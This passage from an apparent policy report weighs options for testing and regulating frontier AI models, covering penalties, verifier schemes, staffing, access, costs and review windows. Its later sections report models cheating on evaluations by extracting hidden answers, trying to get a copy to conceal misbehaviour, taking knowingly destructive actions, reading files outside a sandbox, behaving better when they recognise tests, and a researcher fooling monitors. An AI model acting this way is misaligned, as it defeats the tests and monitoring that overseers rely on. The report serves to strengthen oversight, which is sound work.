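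Raising the chance of detection may be easier than raising the fine. If the regulator re-tested every model, the fine in the example would have to exceed only $400 million, or about $222 million if its tests also found the fault 90% of the time. There are too many types of car for the government to test them all, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator might be able to afford one good re-test of each major model.

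Taking away the company's gain as well as fining it helps only a little. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would still have to exceed $1.8 billion, because the company keeps its gain the other nine times out of ten. A better addition is to make a company that gets caught submit its next models to government testing before release. A similar threat worked on Volkswagen. The penalty *F* includes everything the company loses, so it would include months of delay on a new model, which could cost far more than a fine.

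Some penalties do exceed $2 billion. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a US criminal penalty of $2.8 billion over its diesel cars. But prosecutors had proof of deliberate fraud, whereas an AI developer could usually claim an honest mistake with an immature test. A court might then impose much less than the maximum, and the developer would anticipate that. Fines also won't stop a developer that sincerely believes its dangerous model is safe. Re-tests can catch that error, but only if somebody runs them before the model does damage.

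### Government examiners first, private verifiers later

A government may want private verifiers eventually but have no good ones to license yet. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), addresses this by changing the arrangement over time. The plan would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't exempt a rich laboratory that sells nothing.

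Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and a model's ability to act on its own or escape control. The government would set and regularly update minimum standards for these frameworks. It could change the technical details as the science improved, but it couldn't reduce the margin of safety.

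Somebody then has to examine the developers in each area, and ARI would change who does it in three phases.

| Phase | Who examines each developer |
|---|---|
| One | The government |
| Two | The government, and a private verifier that the developer chooses |
| Three | A private verifier that the developer chooses, and another that the government assigns |

An area would move to private verifiers only after an official had certified that there were enough accredited verifiers to do the work. Hacking might therefore reach phase three while the government still did all the examining for biological weapons. The government would keep doing some examinations in every area and phase, so that its staff stayed competent and could check the verifiers' work against their own.

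ARI expects the government to run short of examiners' time rather than expertise. If each developer needs two examinations in each of five areas, five developers would need 50 per cycle, and any new developer or danger would add more. ARI accepts that a market of private verifiers may never develop, and the plan would still work without one if Congress paid for enough government examiners.

Under ARI's proposal, private verifiers could decide whether a developer had followed its framework, but only the government could ever decide whether the framework was good enough, which is a political choice about how much danger to accept. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier make both decisions.

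The plan also includes safeguards against verifiers favoring developers. Developers would pay their fees into a fund managed by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and examiners would face limits on taking jobs at companies they had examined. In the paired examinations in phase three, if the developer's chosen verifier found nothing wrong and the assigned one found a serious fault, the regulator would investigate the difference.

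Under ARI's proposal, verifiers would have some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same area, but would lose it as officials came to rely on them. The FRONTIER Act would protect them from the start. ARI would also limit the government's emergency power more tightly than the Act would. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

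This sequence has some precedent. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation and healthcare had learned from years of access to companies' information, which helped them write standard guidelines that private auditors could later apply. But ARI's plan starts with the phase that requires the most government experts, when the government has the least experience. ARI also doesn't list the criteria for moving to private verifiers or say how large the government's permanent share should be, so an administration that wanted to save money could move early and shrink that share. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so phase three might never begin.

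### A self-regulator for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that industry and government share one institution modeled on FINRA. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

The AI version would write and run the tests, with federal agencies and national laboratories helping on national security. Industry would provide most of its money, so that it could pay for top researchers and enough computing power. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. A model would count as "frontier" if it scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. The White House's framework, by contrast,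 reportedly exempts open models.

Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later create its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

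Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly supported the proposal, and Kahn reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

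Many critics doubt that a body can police the companies that pay for it. Kahn describes complaints that FINRA favours brokerages over investors. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, Graham Steele (2026) accepts self-regulation as one part of the system but not as a substitute for public rules.

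Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objected to the voluntary start. He wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards, and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Hassabis gives no date for that change and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If the companies had a say in that decision, they could keep the voluntary stage going for years.

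In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy experts, call the general idea reasonable but incomplete. They compare it with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under their proposal, industry money would pay for shared testing equipment and would not go to the people who define what "safe" means. Organisations that already work in the public interest would run the evaluations. A single multiyear agreement would commit a developer to provide both funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

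They also warn that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies, and that some of its findings would be national secrets. They want rules on what to classify to be set before the first such finding, because without limits officials tend to classify more and more. They would have the body certify a company's testing and monitoring procedures rather than a single version of a model, because developers keep changing their models.

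The government's part in the plan has since become uncertain. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering such a body, and Kahn adds that the SEC would have overseen it. Hassabis hoped it would be running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

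By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to create the body themselves, under the proposed name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that it would have no government oversight. It would therefore lack the feature that most distinguished Hassabis's plan from ordinary self-regulation. The companies could still agree on better tests than any of them uses now, but nobody outside the industry could make them publish a bad result or delay a launch.

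FINRA shows why the overseer matters. Its rules require members of the public to outnumber industry representatives on its board, a safeguard that dates from an SEC enforcement action against its predecessor in 1996. In November 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported that FINRA had asked to give industry the majority. FINRA needs the SEC's approval for that change, whereas the body that the three AI companies are planning could make a similar change without outside approval.

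## Who has the skill and access to test well

Nguyen and colleagues expect that an overseer's scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, since this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Outside testers' independence is of little use if they can't test a model competently. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning should have little trouble finding people who understand frontier models, because many of them already work for the three companies.

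### Whether governments can hire the right people

Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June 2026 that checking frontier developers takes "extreme technical experts" whom government agencies will struggle to recruit. Agencies can't match private salaries, buy large amounts of computing power quickly or offer the working conditions such people expect, and the law often forbids them to try. Ball therefore prefers licensed private auditors. At the time, he was about to join OpenAI and had ties to Fathom, which promotes such auditors.

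UK AISI has done much of what Ball thinks agencies can't do. It has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The AI Security Institute pays more than ordinary government salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. *Misuse Red Team*, its advertisement for researchers who attack models' safeguards, lists most salaries at between £65,000 and £145,000, including the allowance. At the highest level, an allowance of £70,395 almost doubles the base salary of £74,605.

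METR, a private evaluator, offers $286,000 to $503,000 in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, so the top of the British scale is still well below the bottom of METR's. Part of the gap reflects the difference between London and California. The institute also offers early access to several developers' models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish, which evidently makes up for some of the difference in pay.

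The British record is good evidence that a government can recruit these people. It is weaker evidence about US federal agencies, which have different pay rules. Skilled staff can also make serious mistakes, as UK AISI's accident in July showed.

CAISI has less than a third as many staff as UK AISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which suggests that CAISI has fewer than about 70. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Many people in Washington consider its technical team one of the best in government.

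CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. MeriTalk reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would then become acting director.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November CAISSI still had no permanent director and had lost other staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

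Accounts conflict on how much work continued during this period. Ball cites reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model and couldn't talk to other agencies. Transformer's sources said testing and research continued as before, though the two accounts could describe different weeks.

Burns's removal doesn't fit Ball's explanation very well. Burns had worked at a frontier developer and was willing to work for the government, so low pay hadn't deterred him. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Higher salaries wouldn't solve that problem, though a private evaluator might be better protected from it.

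The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the office's safety and compliance units together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027. Filling them all would bring the two units to about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

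The office has struggled to hire senior staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had not yet appointed a head of safety or a lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as chief scientific adviser. One of its early recruits came from Google and another from UK AISI, so public bodies also compete with each other for staff.

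Private evaluators also have limited capacity. METR pays well, but it acknowledges that it can't yet run evaluations with the "scale, reliability, and speed" that a formal role in regulation would require. If a law required licensed verification next year, one of the most experienced candidates might not be ready. METR says it also gives the EU AI Office technical help and works with UK AISI, so governments and private evaluators rely to some extent on the same few experts.

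### What each level of access can show

A tester with ordinary access can learn how a product behaves for customers but may learn very little about what the underlying model can do. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Another company, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 sent about 8% of the tasks in a general test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A low score could mean that Fable 5 couldn't do the tasks, that it refused to, or that a different model answered.

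Testing a version without safeguards mostly removes this uncertainty, but the result won't show why the model acted as it did. The model's raw reasoning can help explain that. For example, it may show that the model solved a task by finding the answer key.

Internal records cover events that no outside test would reproduce, such as what happened when the developer's staff used the model for real work. They can also show whether the developer monitors its models properly. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that future models might learn to evade monitoring instead of learning to behave. METR considers it impossible to check for this in a traditional pre-release test, because the tester needs deep access to the developer's internal systems.

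Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal computations and retrain it to see what abilities emerge. Anthropic used this kind of analysis on Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The analysis indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping. A tester who saw only the model's output might have mistaken these actions for clumsiness.

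Developers of closed models rarely share their weights, but testers can get the weights of open-weight models themselves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that METR evaluated two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement. Outside testers of such models have the most complete technical access to the model but no access to the developer's staff or internal records.

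### What outside testers received

In 2025, outside testers mostly tested single models around the time of their release. For example, METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it came out in November. METR's access grew considerably in 2026. This table summarises what METR and other private testers could use.

| Test in 2026 | What the tester could use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's test of Fable 5 | The model with its safeguards | The model refused almost everything on the most dangerous subjects |
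| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning and information about internal incidents | Access was through an online interface, without the weights |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information about their use and monitoring | Any company could withdraw without the public knowing |
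| A METR researcher's work inside Anthropic | Anthropic's internal systems | The work covered one company's monitoring software |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the four companies for the period from February 16 to March 16. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. A tester with access only to the companies' public products couldn't have reached this conclusion, because it depended on how the companies used and supervised their agents.

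The researcher inside Anthropic spent weeks playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This suggests monitoring a model's reasoning can be very valuable, at least while models still write down their plans.

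Testers often have little time with a model, and before some releases they get only days. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The White House framework allows the government up to 30 days. Even a long test can be misleading if it examines an early version of the model. UK AISI found that the final version of Mythos Preview differed substantially in ability from the early version it first tested. Testers who start early therefore need time to repeat their most important tests on the finished model.

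Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. The European Commission can demand access, so it may now have stronger rights than UK AISI but fewer technical staff to use them.

### What developers, governments and private evaluators have caught

Developers can share some of their skill at getting the best performance out of a model. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for connecting a model to coding tools.

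Developers can also see how their models behave in everyday use. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of AI and found troubling incidents, which it shared with METR. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR's main tests measured software skills and would not have reliably revealed this.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has good links to people with access to British government secrets. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the institute. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It can therefore ask people who track real attackers which AI abilities would help those attackers.

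But UK AISI's best-documented discoveries don't seem to depend on secret intelligence. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable all list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. UK AISI has a team that specialises in breaking safeguards and builds automated tools to do it, so skill and practice may explain these results better than secret intelligence does.

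The comparison with CAISI is suggestive but not very fair. The two bodies may have had different instructions or different amounts of time, and developers chose which findings to publish. CAISI can also test in classified settings, and its most important findings might never become public.

Private evaluators can compare models from competing companies. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. OpenAI could have measured how often its own model cheated, but couldn't easily have known how that compared with other companies' models. A government body with access to several developers' models could make the same comparison.

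An outsider can also notice a problem by asking basic questions. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on sabotage, its follow-up questions helped Anthropic discover that its staff had misunderstood each other about whether the company's training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. METR knew the model no better than Anthropic did, but it needed Anthropic's staff to answer its questions.

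### Cheating and saturated benchmarks

Even a tester with excellent staff and access may not get a clear result. METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks and recording how long each would take a human expert. A ten-hour horizon means the model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take the expert ten hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol made this measurement almost meaningless by cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

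| How METR counted a task on which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

There are reasonable arguments for each way of counting the cheating. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may well have been able to do it honestly, and finding hidden answers is a hacking skill. If a law set its limit at 50 hours, the model would pass or fail depending on which method METR used.

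METR, the outside tester, didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it had to rely partly on the developer's own evidence. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Another problem is saturation, which happens when models become too good for a test to measure. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take an expert 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached that range. METR is working on a harder version, which it expects to run on models over the next 6 to 18 months. Developers will probably have released several new models by then.

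Test results also depend on how much effort the testers put in and how they set up the test. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two competent teams could therefore get different results from the same model without either making an obvious mistake. This problem affects all five options, because a regulator, a verifier and a developer would all be using the same immature methods.

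### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, from clues such as an artificial scenario or a task that is unusually easy to check. They may then behave better than they would in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both how able models are to distinguish tests from real use and how inclined they are to do so. A model may be able to identify a test when asked but never mention the possibility otherwise.

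In early 2026, Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often produced text saying that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's true inclinations without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

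Counting how often a model mentions being tested can understate how often it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did, but other analysis suggested that it could often recognise them without saying so. Anthropic also found significant rates of test recognition in Mythos 5, which didn't always say when it recognised a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more than earlier models did, and its internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour, so a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it.

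OpenAI acknowledges that models' ability to recognize tests also limits what its alignment tests can show about GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it is harder to tell whether Astra noticed it was being tested.

A pass could be weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of the situations it believes are real. If it can't recognise tests, its chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A clean record would then be excellent evidence that the model's rate of misbehaviour was below 10%.

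Now suppose the same model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of all tests, so its chance of passing all 100 rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The tester therefore learns far less from a perfect score. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model keeps failing to recognise some of them. These figures are illustrative, and they assume the worst case, in which the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test.

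In a test of ability, by contrast, a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But a model that fails may have failed on purpose, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory. Results that show a dangerous ability are therefore usually easier to interpret than results that don't.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models seemed much better behaved, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that simply rewarded clean results would encourage models that avoid detection.

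Evidence from real use can help, because it gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Anthropic monitors its models in real use and found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception by Mythos 5.1. But an outside partner testing the same model saw it exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Monitoring and testing can find different problems, so a tester should ideally have the results of both.

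### How to find out who tests best

Most of the evidence about who tests well comes from cases in which the testers had different levels of access, amounts of time and versions of a model. A blind comparison would be much more informative. Organisers could give the same model to its developer, UK AISI, CAISI and several private evaluators, with equal time and computing power. The teams wouldn't see each other's work, and the judges would read the reports without knowing who wrote them.

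The organisers could also prepare several copies of the model and train hidden flaws into some of them. One copy might insert a weakness into computer code whenever its input contained a particular phrase. Each team would have to identify the flawed copies and describe their flaws. The judges could then count false alarms as well as missed dangers, since counting only missed dangers would give a perfect score to a tester that failed every model.

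If the outside teams did as well as the developer, skill would be a weak reason to leave testing to developers. If they caught up only after receiving internal records, the case for a legal right to those records would be stronger. Ball's argument would gain support if private evaluators clearly beat government teams under equal conditions.

The organisers could estimate the total number of real flaws with a method that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four probably remain. If the teams use similar methods, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

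Artificial flaws have a drawback too, because they may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour in its assessment of the four companies. The comparison should therefore include later checks against what the model did in real use.

Developers might not volunteer for a contest that could show that outsiders are better at finding their mistakes. The European Commission could probably arrange a limited version anyway when it has legal grounds to evaluate a model. It could appoint two teams of outside experts and keep each team's results from the other until both have finished.

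## What each option costs in money and time

Having two teams of experts test the same model costs about twice as much as having one. Under government testing, taxpayers pay most of the cost. Under supervised developer testing, the developer pays for the tests and taxpayers pay for the inspectors. A developer would normally pay a licensed verifier's fees, and it pays for its own tests under disclosure and self-certification. The developer also bears the cost of waiting for a result, which for a frontier model can easily exceed the cost of the tests.

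### What governments spend now

Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), allocated £66 million to UK AISI for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. This money was meant to continue the institute's existing work. On October 24, 2026, the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over four years, the new money would raise the institute's annual budget by half.

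CAISI has had far less money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* valued the extra £120 million at $161 million. At that exchange rate, UK AISI's planned £60 million is worth about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's budget, even though most frontier developers are American.

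The Trump administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while NIST's laboratory budget as a whole would shrink, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Congress still hadn't settled the 2027 budget in November, and temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

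The EU AI Office is easier to compare by staff than by budget because it is part of the European Commission. Its safety and compliance units have 71 people.

### How many staff a government would need

Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. They divided the number of staff who do this kind of work at existing American regulators by each industry's revenue, then applied the ratio to an American AI industry worth $25 billion.

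| Industry | Regulator's audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Range when scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.2 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues expect AI to resemble the industries near the top of the table if it stays risky and a few companies continue to dominate it. But the nuclear figure is based on only 36 people and a market of about half a billion dollars, so a small error in either would change it a lot. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much testing is needed. If the AI industry's revenue quadrupled, this method would give four times as many auditors, even if the same five companies released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues call the result a first, simplistic estimate.

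They checked it by estimating the work needed for one new model or major update. Assuming the risks remain high, they thought a standard benchmark would take one to three people for a week. Each of the four most demanding kinds of model test, such as having weapons experts probe the model for dangerous knowledge, would take 10 to 100 people for a month. Together, those four would take 40 to 400 months of one person's work. A body that tested ten models a year would need 33 to 333 full-time staff for these tests alone. "Hundreds" of staff is plausible, but only towards the upper end of that range.

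UK AISI's planned budget, which includes computing and outside research, is about £300,000 ($400,000) for each of its roughly 200 employees. At that rate, $20 million a year would support about 50 people at CAISI, $28 million about 70, and Obernolte's $100 million about 250. Only the last of these is in the range that Stein and colleagues had in mind.

### What developers pay

In comments to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while the Certification Working Group considered audit costs modest compared with the cost of developing an AI system. Protofect, another commenter, said the price varied widely with the company's size, the complexity of its data and the importance of AI to its product.

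When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system, costing about €170,000, would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission estimated that building a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That cost is harder to bear for a start-up, which may have only one product, than for a large company that can spread it over many.

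None of these figures describes a frontier developer. METR's inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI models, not counting anyone's time, which gives some idea of the scale. Suppose a full assessment by a licensed verifier cost $5 million. The FRONTIER Act would require one every six months, so a developer in the top tier would pay $30 million over three years. That is 0.3% of the $10 billion a company must have spent on AI over the same period to be in that tier.

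A rule adds less than the full cost of the tests, because developers already run many of them. Disclosure mostly adds the work of writing reports and deciding what to redact. Supervised developer testing can add more, since the regulator may demand tests that the developer would not otherwise run.

### Charging fees, as the FDA does

Stein and colleagues suggest funding public testers with both public money and industry fees. American drug regulation has worked this way since 1992, when companies agreed to pay the FDA for faster reviews. Before then, a review commonly took more than two years. In fiscal 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approved the drug, plus about $440,000 a year for each approved product. A small company can get the application fee waived for its first application.

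In return, the FDA aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months and on urgent ones within six. For drugs with new active ingredients, that period starts after a 60-day initial check.

If five frontier developers each released two major models a year and paid the same application fee, the fees would total $47 million a year, more than four times CAISI's 2026 budget. But an AI regulator would depend on a handful of companies, while the FDA collects fees from hundreds. If one developer skipped a release, the regulator's revenue would drop noticeably, so a fixed annual charge would be safer than a fee per model.

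In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. Still, an AI regulator that accepted fees in exchange for faster testing would need enough staff to finish its tests on time without rushing them.

### The price of a clean record

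More money can buy more confidence in a result, but the price rises quickly. Suppose a model passes *n* independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, a tester can set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

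The table shows the cost at $10 and $50 per trial. The $10 figure is illustrative, and $50 is roughly the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on UK AISI's Zero Energy network.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
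| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30 million | $150 million |

Showing that a model's failure rate is ten times lower costs ten times as much. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough, because a model that handled a million risky requests a day would still fail about 100 times a day. If the model fails once during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to show a rate that low.

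The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Asking a model one question 30,000 times mostly shows how it answers that question. To assess the risk of rare disasters, a regulator therefore needs evidence about the model's safeguards and how the developer monitors it, as well as repeated trials.

### Why agent tests cost more, and what duplicates add

A model can answer a multiple-choice question in seconds, and software can mark the answer. A test of an AI agent may take hours and thousands of steps. Experts have to build a simulated network for the test, restore it after each run and make sure the agent doesn't escape it. A person or another AI model then has to read a long record of the run to check whether the agent solved the task legitimately.

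Time can therefore be a bigger constraint than computing costs. Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours. At that speed, 30,000 runs would take 18 years one after another, or about a week with 1,000 copies of the network running at once.

If CAISI, UK AISI, the European Commission and a licensed verifier each ran 30,000 trials at $10 per trial, they would spend $1.2 million in total. If all the trials were clean and the four bodies pooled their results, they could rule out failure rates above 1 in 40,000. Without pooling, each could rule out only rates above 1 in 10,000, so the other $900,000 would add very little and would be better spent on different tests.

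Duplicate testing also takes up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to explain the model to each body, set up access and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. One commenter in NTIA's report suggested a shared board for risk assessment standards, so that auditors wouldn't each have to pay to develop their own. Testers could share simulated networks in the same way, though a fault in a shared network would affect everyone's results.

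### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

People in Washington debated review windows of 14, 30 and 90 days in 2026. Executive Order 14409 gave the government up to 30 days with a model that a developer volunteers. Stein and colleagues estimate that a thorough attack on a model by outside experts takes about a month. A 14-day window would therefore allow little beyond existing tests. Ninety days would leave time to report a fault, wait for the developer to fix it and test the model again.

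In June, Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued against delay. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and the developer recovers much of that cost in the first few months after release. Then competitors catch up and profit margins fall, so each week of waiting is "eating into the narrow window". Ball's future employer, OpenAI, had an obvious interest in this argument, but the economics are plausible.

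This table assumes that a new model would stay ahead of its rivals for 180 days and earn $10 million a day in that time. The last column assumes that a disastrous failure would cost the developer $20 billion, about what the grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing. None of these numbers comes from an AI company.

| Review window | Share of the lead lost | Revenue lost | Fall in the chance of disaster that would repay the wait |
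|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | $140 million | 0.7 percentage points |
| 30 days | 17% | $300 million | 1.5 percentage points |
| 90 days | 50% | $900 million | 4.5 percentage points |

On these assumptions, one day's delay costs more than 30 rounds of the $300,000 test. A regulator that saved money on staff and kept developers waiting would cost them more than it saved. Doubling a testing team to finish two weeks earlier would be well worth the expense to the developer, which is a good argument for letting developers pay for the extra staff through fees.

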